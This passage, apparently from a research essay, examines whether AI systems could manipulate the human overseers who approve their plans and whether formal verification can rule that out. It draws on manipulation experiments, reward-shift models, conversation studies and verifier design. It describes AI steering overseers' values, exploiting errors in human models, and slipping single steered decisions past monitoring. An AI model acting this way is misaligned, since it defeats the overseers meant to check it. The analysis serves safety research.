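The ban does not apply to research before a product reaches the market. Starace and colleagues report that the European Commission's guidelines on the Act confirm this for systems built only to study deceptive stimuli. Without the exemption, experiments such as DISARM might be hard to run in Europe.

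The Commission's voluntary code treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. This makes sense for a chatbot that misleads voters, since it may still be easy to switch off. But a developer could measure a model's influence on the public under the first heading and test the off switch under the second, without testing whether the model can influence the people who operate the switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* connects the two risks, noting that manipulation could help an AI system evade oversight, although its section on manipulation deals mainly with misuse by people.

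### Manipulative methods and changed decisions

Both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Before releasing a model, however, a developer can more easily test what it does than what results it has. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind investigated whether the two are related in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements.

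About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support a policy. It was instructed either to use specific manipulative methods or to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and decided whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. Participants learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

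The researchers used another language model to look for eight methods in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The tested model used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views on policy or acted on them. On three of the four measures, both versions had more effect than the cards.

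The results on investment and health were more mixed. In the investment experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing views or getting people to invest their own bonus. In the health experiments, it reversed more views than the other version. The researchers did not count manipulative methods in these conversations, so only the policy experiments allow a direct comparison between methods and results.

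The result fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that facts and evidence persuade people better than most special techniques, though failing to find a difference does not prove that the methods have no effect. How often each version manipulated people depends on the definition. If manipulation means using one of the eight methods, the first version manipulated people more than three times as often as the second. If it means hidden influence, both versions manipulated people throughout, because both concealed their goal.

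A specification could limit such methods, since they appear in the text of the messages. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the methods are objectionable even when they fail, because they show no respect for a person's judgement. However, the limit might do little to protect an overseer's decisions. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed more to fear or guilt, and more likely to agree where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. But if the appeals themselves put people off, a system that learned to avoid them would look less manipulative and win more approvals.

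## Requiring that values and choices be the person's own

Limits on an AI system's methods do not ensure that an overseer who approves a plan is acting on their own values. An authenticity condition requires the overseer to do so. If it worked, it would also fix the red-shoes test's flaw of taking people's tastes as given.

Philosophers treat authenticity as part of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes authenticity from competence, which includes rational thought and self-control. Autonomy also differs from freedom to act. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman gives the example of hypnosis, which changes what people want to do without stopping them from doing it.

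### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Frankfurt argued that people act on a will of their own if the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. He later added that they must endorse that desire wholeheartedly.

This condition covers some cases that other definitions of manipulation miss. For example, definitions based on hidden influence don't cover open nagging. But if an overseer gives in to nagging and wishes they could have ignored it, they have acted on a desire they reject, so their approval fails Frankfurt's test.

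The meaning of endorsement is less clear. If endorsing a desire means admitting that one has it, an addict can endorse a craving that is ruining their life. If it means approving of the desire, the condition excludes too much, because people don't approve of many traits that are their own. An overseer who stops a contract out of stubbornness has still made their own decision, even if they dislike being stubborn.

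A more serious problem is that manipulation can produce the endorsement as well as the desire. Requiring a third-order desire that approves of the second-order one doesn't solve this, because manipulation could produce that desire too, and there is no natural place to stop adding levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on strict accounts of this type, how a person came to have their higher-order attitudes doesn't affect whether that person is self-governing.

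### When someone else implants the endorsement

Alfred Mele's best-known case shows why the origin of a person's values might matter. Ann is a philosopher who loves her subject and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications and hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann, without Beth's knowledge. Beth is then devoted to philosophy, and when she reflects on her new priorities, she endorses them wholeheartedly.

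By Frankfurt's test, Beth is now as autonomous as Ann. Mele disagrees, because the two women acquired their values in different ways. An AI system could similarly get an overseer to want a contract and to be glad that they want it. Requiring that all of a person's desires fit together does not help because, as Christman observes, manipulation can produce a coherent set of desires, or even a whole coherent life.

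Historical accounts therefore add a condition on how the desire arose. In Gerald Dworkin's early version, people are autonomous if they identify with their desires and nobody has manipulated or deceived them into doing so. This gives the right answer about Beth, but using it to define manipulation would be circular.

Christman avoids the circle by considering what the person would make of the process. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

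1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. their self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The answer depends on whether we consider Beth's resistance before or after the brainwashing. She would surely have fought it beforehand, but afterwards she might watch a film of the procedure and feel grateful. Under the second condition, her gratitude is discounted if the procedure damaged her ability to reflect, but a verifier would have to know which influences do such damage to apply that condition. Robert Young had suggested that a desire is one's own if one still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Christman replies that a person who was conditioned severely enough could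 identify with the desire even then.

A list of forbidden methods would not be enough either. Christman argues that for any method, one can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their choices that way. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to remove the craving for cigarettes, and the new indifference would then express the smoker's own values. So a record of what an AI system did to an overseer is not enough to determine whether the resulting values are authentic, because that also depends on the overseer's attitude to the process.

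Derk Pereboom uses implanted motives to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. He describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills White for his own advantage, after reasoning about it and endorsing his motive.

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning selfish just before he starts to deliberate.
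2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His community trained him to reason that way as a child.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where physical causes determine everything.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no difference between one case on the list and the next is relevant to responsibility, so Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. The list raises an awkward question for anyone who proposes an authenticity condition about where motives become a person's own between the button and an upbringing.

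Some compatibilists offer a soft-line reply, which looks for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) finds one in the button case, where, as its title indicates, the interference undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. John Martin Fischer, to whom Pereboom replies in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, accepts that Plum can be responsible even if someone designed him from the start. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, takes a harder line and resists the intuition that a radically manipulated person is not free and responsible.

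Even if McKenna is right about responsibility, that offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on an overseer. A hospital could perhaps fairly blame a manager for signing a ruinous contract while acting on implanted values. But the manager's job was to act as a check on the AI system, which they can't do if the system chose their values. Turyn's account comes closer to what a definition of control needs, because an irresistible message may likewise leave an overseer's ability to judge the contract intact but keep them from using it.

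### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. The usual models of AI decisions contain one reward function, which gives a value to every step. Theirs contains a family of them. Write s for the state of the world, a for the AI's action and θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The main parts of the model are:

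- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′;
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the value of that step as judged by the person in cognitive state θ.

The AI's action can change θ, and the value of a step can depend on θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

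In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories each day or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day; otherwise, he has his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob values a day of conspiracy theories at −100 and a day without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. Each version of Bob applies his ratings to every day, including days when he would think differently.

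The table shows how eight objectives for the AI would score three days of each treatment, if Bob starts with his ordinary views.

| Objective | Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 | show |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | show |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | leave alone |
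| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been each day without the AI | 30 | −300 | leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, but the AI must not alter how his views develop | 30 | ruled out | leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is today, ignoring later days | 10 | −100 | leave alone |
| Privileged reward | one Bob that the designers choose, here the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 | show |
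| ParetoUD | every Bob there could be | allowed | ruled out | leave alone |

Real-time reward is −100 on the first day, when Bob still dislikes the theories, and 100 on each of the next two. Final reward is 100 for all three days, because the converted Bob also approves of his conversion.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward when an AI can permanently change a person. If the changed person's ratings would on average be higher, by any fixed margin, than the original person's ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Real-time reward resembles the goal of a recommender system that counts clicks. Final reward resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their views.

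Initial reward protects Bob only because he started with ordinary views. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have kept him one, and if he had later dropped those beliefs, it would have converted him back. Maximising initial reward can also move people away from the values it is based on. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward urges him into poetry and keeps him there, although by his own later judgement he loses 10 units of reward a day. The myopic objective has the same result, and so does the natural shifts objective, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Myopic reward also favours clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which makes them lose trust in the recommendations.

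The two most cautious objectives avoid these outcomes mostly by doing nothing. "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

E[value of the policy; θ] ≥ E[value of inaction; θ] for every reachable θ.

From the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD selects one for which no alternative would make one self better off without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues compare the objectives on five examples. Constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five and ParetoUD in four, if serving ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait example. In the remaining example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD permits the AI to make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks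 two. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

Their most telling example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she has more energy. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though some would find the nudging paternalistic. No objective calculated from the model alone can lead the AI to do both, because the two cases differ only in what the numbers stand for. Even a verifier with a complete and accurate record of how a person's evaluations change could not tell manipulation from encouragement.

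### Choosing the self that judges

Adding up the ratings of different selves does not avoid the choice between them. If Bob abhorred becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might rate the first day much lower than −100. His rating would have to be below −32,750 to protect him for a year under real-time reward. But the converted Bob could raise his ratings in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two would go on outbidding each other forever.

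Another option is to define a person's own values as those an idealised version of them would hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. This is appealing because a wiser Bob would probably reject the conspiracy theories and a wiser Diana might welcome the nudge. But nobody can ask these wiser people what they want, so somebody has to predict it. If the AI system makes the prediction, it gains influence over what counts as its overseer's "real" values.

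The system may also influence whichever actual self does the judging. It can plainly influence later selves, and it can influence an earlier self too if it talks to people before the designers record their values. Asking people about their values again at intervals does not reliably fix this, because someone whose values the system has already changed may confirm the new ones. ParetoUD even gives a veto to selves that would exist only if the AI created them. Suppose the AI could teach Bob to check his sources. Bob might love the lessons, but the conspiracy theorist he could have become would hate them, so the AI could not teach him.

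Max Harms describes a man who on Monday wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise. But the man is wary of changing himself and does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that aimed at whatever he wants on Monday might rearrange them anyway. Harms thinks the AI should ignore the man's wishes about his future self and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. A reader replied that the man both wants and does not want the change, so the AI should ask him to clarify. Harms objected that the AI need not share the man's confusion. If the AI is sure it knows his desires better than he does, it has no reason to ask him, or to stop when he tells it to.

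A person's instructions can conflict over time, just as their desires can, even though following instructions seems safer than guessing at desires. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to order fast food anyway. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it overrides what she wanted at the other time. And if training rewards the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to please without them.

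### Legitimate ways for values to change

Keeping everyone's values fixed would rule out education, therapy and most friendships. Nora Ammann calls the task of distinguishing acceptable changes from unacceptable ones the problem of legitimate value change. Because human values are malleable, an AI system can do wrong either by changing them illegitimately or by preventing a legitimate change. Under proposals of this kind, including hers, the legitimacy of a change depends on how it happens as well as on the resulting values.

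Perhaps the most attractive version requires that people be able to notice a change as it happens, question it and turn back. Diana could agree to try the trainer for a month and cancel on any morning. A student who takes up philosophy can drop the course. Beth had no such opportunity, which explains why her new values seem imposed even though they are the same as Ann's. The proposal allows people to arrive at values that would once have surprised them, whereas penalties for departing from a baseline discourage this. An auditor can also check whether an overseer had time to reflect, access to opposing arguments and a way to withdraw.

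But the ability to turn back does little to protect someone who no longer wants to. An AI system could offer a way out at every step and make continuing so attractive that the overseer never leaves. After a hundred steps, the overseer might hold values they would have rejected at the start. Empowerment has the same weakness, because it counts options that a person no longer wants to use.

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate changes in their own reward functions. The man who wants to want to exercise could then give a high value to becoming keen on exercise through coaching and a very low one to becoming keen through brain surgery, and the AI would not have to guess which of his wishes takes priority. But these evaluations are higher-order desires of the kind Frankfurt described, and an AI that can change what someone wants may also be able to change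 how they want to change.

Harms would start from examples instead of a definition. He proposes choosing a narrow set of familiar tasks, working out as fully as possible what manipulation would look like in them, and training the AI to remain passive everywhere else. Designers could then gradually widen the set. A reader worried that the examples would mix different ideas about manipulation, leaving what the AI learned to chance. Starting with uncontroversial cases reduces this risk, but Bob and Diana suggest that the disagreements begin early.

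### Measuring authenticity in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure authenticity in ordinary use of an AI system. They describe people as situationally disempowered in so far as:

1. they believe false things about the world;
2. they make value judgements that do not reflect what they themselves value;
3. they act, or let the AI act for them, in ways that conflict with what they value.

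The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, when they care more about the forest. Or it might write a public comment for them that does not express their view. The researchers use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and they think people have to discover their values for themselves.

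Transcripts rarely show a person's lasting principles, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for cases in which the AI confirmed false beliefs or users left moral judgements or value-laden decisions to it. Language models screened out some conversations and rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

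More than 95 percent of these ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That standard is lenient on such a short scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers present the results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

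The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

This zero is weak evidence that people's value judgements remained their own. The method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation, so it relies on the user's own later judgement. Someone in Beth's position would have nothing to report. Even among users whose beliefs were affected, most kept believing what the AI had confirmed. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a likely lower bound. They could not follow users across conversations, and other AI systems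 may have quite different rates.

The measure of potential can err in the other direction. A user who asks for a moral verdict may have thought carefully about whom to trust, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is not in itself disempowering. An overseer who relies on an AI's advice about a contract might be acting entirely on their own values, yet could get the same high rating as one who had stopped thinking.

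In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions were rated well below average, but those signs often consisted of the user's regret. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the people who gave ratings may have changed as well as the models.

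If training rewarded the system for such ratings, it could learn to encourage the delegation that the study measures. Sharma and colleagues tested a related possibility with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a human. It was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the program to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers did not substantially change the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. The program did not favour such answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably steer the system away from them.

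## Whether a verifier can check conditions on beliefs and values

If people agreed on a non-manipulation condition that referred to an overseer's beliefs and values, proving that an AI system meets it would require finding out what a real overseer believes and values and including this in the world model. The proof would hold only if the real overseer behaved like the modelled one.

### Putting the overseer into the world model

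According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Where the model cannot predict exactly, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. Positions and speeds are enough for a rule about a robot arm, but for a rule about manipulation, the model must also represent the overseer's beliefs and how messages change them.

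The framework permits variables for beliefs and values. A predicate can refer to things nobody observes or that never happen, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. It can also use a neural network that has learned to recognise a concept nobody can define. Designers could therefore train a network on examples of manipulation and prove that it would never flag the system's messages. But the proof would not cover manipulation that the network fails to recognise.

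Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy for people to understand, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a list of possible behaviours instead, which works for checking conditions on outcomes. A verifier can check that the robot arm stops in time whatever the person does, without knowing why the person moves. But the list contains no beliefs or values, so it records the same behaviour, "approve", for an overseer who heard good reasons and for one whom the system manipulated.

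Measures of human power also depend on the world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that calculating power requires a world model with the right people, options and consequences, and that sometimes there is no definite answer to whether a model is correct. Heitzig and Potham leave people's actual goals out of their measure, partly because other research has argued that goals change and cannot be identified from behaviour. But their model of human behaviour has to cover every goal a person might have. People act only on the goals they do have, so much of the model describes behaviour that nobody has observed.

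### What behaviour reveals about values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out what people want without knowing how rational they are. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

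p(R) = π.

Suppose an overseer stops the supply contract after a plain description but approves it if the AI adds that two other hospitals have signed. Stopping is worth 0 to the overseer. Two explanations fit this behaviour equally well:

| Explanation | Value of approving after the plain message | Value of approving after the longer message | How the overseer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by reasons | −1 | 1 | always takes the better option |
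| Steered against their values | −1 | −1 | takes the better option after the plain message, approves regardless after the longer one |

The longer message helped the overseer under the first explanation but left them 1 point worse off under the second. The vigilance condition depends on the overseer's true utility, so it is met in the first case and violated in the second. Watching the overseer respond to more of these messages would not show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same responses. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

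They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Such an explanation seems contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

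- the person values nothing and just behaves this way;
- the person values exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational;
- the person values the opposite of what they do, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations takes only slightly more code than a program that reproduces the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. But a simpler argument is enough to show that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish people's values from their exact opposites. If we reverse all the person's values in any sensible explanation and have the planner seek the worst result instead of the best, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour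 stays the same and the program is barely longer.

### Assumptions about how people reason

People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. Designers could build such assumptions into a verifier, but the choice of assumption may determine the verifier's answer in advance. If the verifier assumes that overseers always choose what is best for them, only the first explanation in the table remains, and steering people against their values becomes impossible by definition. If it assumes that news of other buyers sways people regardless of its merits, only the second remains, even for an overseer with good reason to trust those hospitals.

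Economists have long used such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that infer preferences by assuming that people maximise their expected reward, apart from influences the observer cannot see. Even under this assumption, many combinations of preferences and beliefs produce the same choices. Researchers often narrow these down by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, but this would exclude the false beliefs that a test for manipulation should detect.

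Another option is to treat people's goals as known. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players only want to win the game, and could then infer the players' beliefs about where to serve. A hospital manager's goals are harder to state. A wrong assumption may also go unnoticed, because it can fit all past behaviour and give wrong predictions only when circumstances change. If a person is rational, observing their choices in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant. Observing more environments does not necessarily solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the person may not be rational in any of them.

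An observer can learn less about a person's preferences under weaker assumptions about how the person chooses. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first assume only that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as they learn. An observer can then learn which option is best for the person, but not how much better it is. The size of the gains and losses matters for contracts that are usually profitable and occasionally ruinous. The observer can estimate these sizes if the person's choices settle into a known pattern, in which the person is more likely to choose better options according to a fixed formula.

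A verifier could also use an explicit model of human biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites research in which such models improved inferences about what people want. But somebody must first know what the biases are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences and biases together, and notes that different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

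### Reports, brain data and experiments

Another reply is to look at people's reasoning as well as their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. Her choice is the same either way, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could observe that reasoning might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose.

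Brain data might one day provide this kind of evidence about an overseer. But neurons don't come labeled with names like "probability of winning", as a program's variables do. Researchers would need assumptions about the person to establish which brain activity represents a belief and which a desire.

Asking people is an easier way to find out what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce identical records but call for different actions, any method that uses only those records has at least a 50 percent chance of error in one of them. A reliable statement of the person's preferences can show which action is right. But an AI that steers an overseer's decisions may also steer what they report about their values, which would make the statement unreliable. Even without such influence, people's reports can change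 with the order of the questions.

Experiments offer another way to separate values from biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who may misperceive the results. Suppose a supplier makes 40 percent of its deliveries on time, but an overseer remembers half of the late ones as punctual. The supplier then seems punctual for 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of deliveries. If the overseer misremembers every supplier this way, their choices have the same probabilities as those of an accurate overseer with better suppliers. In simulations, programs given up to 800 choices could not tell the two cases apart better than chance.

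Confirmation bias is easier to detect by experiment. A person with this bias discounts bad results more strongly the more they trust an option. If an experimenter makes a trusted option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person abandons it, while a biased person sticks with it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed misperception, such as always remembering a certain share of successes as failures.

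Biechy and colleagues did not test this on people, and they consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use. They also warn that the test risks manipulating the user and want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. A verifier would therefore have to look for biases with genuine evidence, in low-stakes settings, and with the overseer's consent.

### When the AI searches for errors in the model

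Even a good model of the overseer would contain some errors, and an AI that searches for the best plan may find them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in simulated physical tasks. In one task, a planner searched for a series of movements through a door between two rooms, using a learned world model to predict where each series would end. The longer the planner searched, the closer to the goal the model predicted its plans would end. But the plans' success rate in the simulator peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60.

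The planner had found plans that worked only in the model. After 30 rounds, its final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that one of its plans had solved. The model's predictions hardly distinguished the bad plans from the good ones. Adding a check on whether the planned movements matched the predicted ones raised success to 76 percent. Six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner mostly avoided this failure, losing at most 8 percent of the problems they had solved. Tian and colleagues could check each plan by running it in a simulator, but no simulator can show whether a message steered a real overseer against their values.

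A human model can be accurate on average and still fail to prevent manipulation. Suppose an AI can send 1,000 different messages, of which 990 are honest and 10 are irresistible, and the human model misclassifies only one, an irresistible message that it labels harmless. The model is 99.9 percent accurate, and the verifier permits 991 messages. An AI that chose among these at random would send the irresistible one about once in a thousand times, but an AI that chooses the permitted message with the most approvals will send it every time.

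This also weakens the guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a proof that covers n steps, because the error rate ε has to hold in the situations the AI brings about, and those may be the ones where the model is least accurate.

An AI that hedges across several theories of what the overseer wants still has an incentive to steer the overseer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can gain from forcing a new desire on someone if it gives even a small probability to the theory that the new desire is really theirs. Suppose the AI can achieve 10 points by the overseer's original values. It could instead create an easily satisfied desire worth 100 points, but would then achieve only 9.5 points by the original values. If it gives a 1 percent probability to the theory that the new desire counts, it expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4 points from creating it, which is more than 10.

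### When people respond to the system

People also change in response to the system that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. If other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, that record may no longer be a good guide to their safety. A model of the overseer could similarly go out of date as the overseer gets used to the AI.

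An AI can also manipulate people by showing them predictions about themselves. Suppose an AI tells an overseer, "Managers with your priorities approve this contract", and the overseer trusts it enough to do whatever it predicts. The prediction comes true, but so would a prediction that such managers stop the contract. The AI therefore determined the decision by choosing which prediction to show, and checking the model's accuracy would not detect this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that realistic simulations may lead operators to rely too much on predictions that look authoritative, even when they are wrong.

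A safety certificate could also change how people respond to an AI. Heitzig and Potham's model assumes that people can adapt to what the AI has done but do not observe its policy. Overseers would learn something about that policy from a certificate. If they read that a system has passed a test for manipulation, they may check the system's claims less carefully than the people in the model do, and the proof would then no longer apply to them.

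### What a proof could still cover

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that verifying a robot's plan increases confidence only in what the verifier can observe and formalise. Likewise, a proof about human control deserves more confidence when it concerns messages, permissions and physical effects than when it concerns beliefs.

**Limits on messages and recipients.** The strictest proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A verifier could prove, without a model of human psychology, that the AI's messages reach people only as checked proofs. But such an AI can't advise a hospital about suppliers. A looser rule might let the AI write to the staff who prepare a contract but not to the overseer who approves it. A verifier could prove that the AI has no direct channel to the overseer,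 but the AI could still steer the staff, and the overseer could no longer question the AI about the contract.

A verifier can use many models of the overseer and prove that the condition holds in all of them. Suppose that in every model, an overseer who does not want a plan has at most a 5 percent chance of approving it after reading the AI's message. If three overseers must approve each plan and they err independently, an unwanted plan has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of being approved. The bound stays at 5 percent if the same message can mislead all three at once.

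A larger set makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but fewer plans pass, because each must be acceptable even for the most easily steered person in it. If the set includes someone who approves anything, the AI can propose only plans that would be safe without approval.

A verifier that has to consider every model that fits the evidence may be unable to prove anything. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what one can predict about an AI agent from its past decisions and their results. In its example, a medical AI knows the effects of two treatments, but its new patients also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. On a scale of benefit from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that the second treatment is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first, depending on which of the fitting models is correct. An observer therefore can't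 rule out either choice. This result assumes that the agent always chooses what it believes is best. Many overseers would not, and without that assumption even more models fit.

Monitoring can show when the real overseer falls outside the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a safe backup if they appear. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes systems that measure the error in their own models and correct departures from the specification. If the models predict about 50 approvals in 100 decisions and the overseer gives 90, something is clearly wrong. But the AI might steer only one decision in 100, perhaps the ten-year contract. The count might then rise from 50 to 51, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

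Designers can also use a conservative bound, a condition that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, they could assume that the AI controls every decision the overseer makes, and limit the damage those decisions can do. Suppose the AI may propose only one contract a month, each contract ends automatically after a month, and none can cost the hospital more than €10,000. The hospital then loses at most €120,000 a year, even if the AI steers every approval. The contracts must end automatically because a steered overseer might never use a right to cancel. However, the hospital gives up every long contract, including good ones, and the proof shows only that losses are limited, not that the overseer is in control.

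In some narrow domains, so few outcomes are dangerous that designers can rule them out directly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote off switch or a time limit. If an AI persuaded a laboratory manager to order a banned sequence, the synthesiser still could not make it. Nor could it make the sequence for a researcher who needed it for a vaccine, because this protection takes the decision away from everyone, including the overseer.

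In other narrow tasks, the overseer still decides but the right answer is known. For example, a pharmacist might approve doses that an AI proposes, within limits set by doctors. A verifier can prove, without modelling what the pharmacist believes, that no approved dose exceeds those limits. However, the proof would still hold if the pharmacist approved everything, and it does not cover poor choices within the limits, where the pharmacist's judgement matters most.
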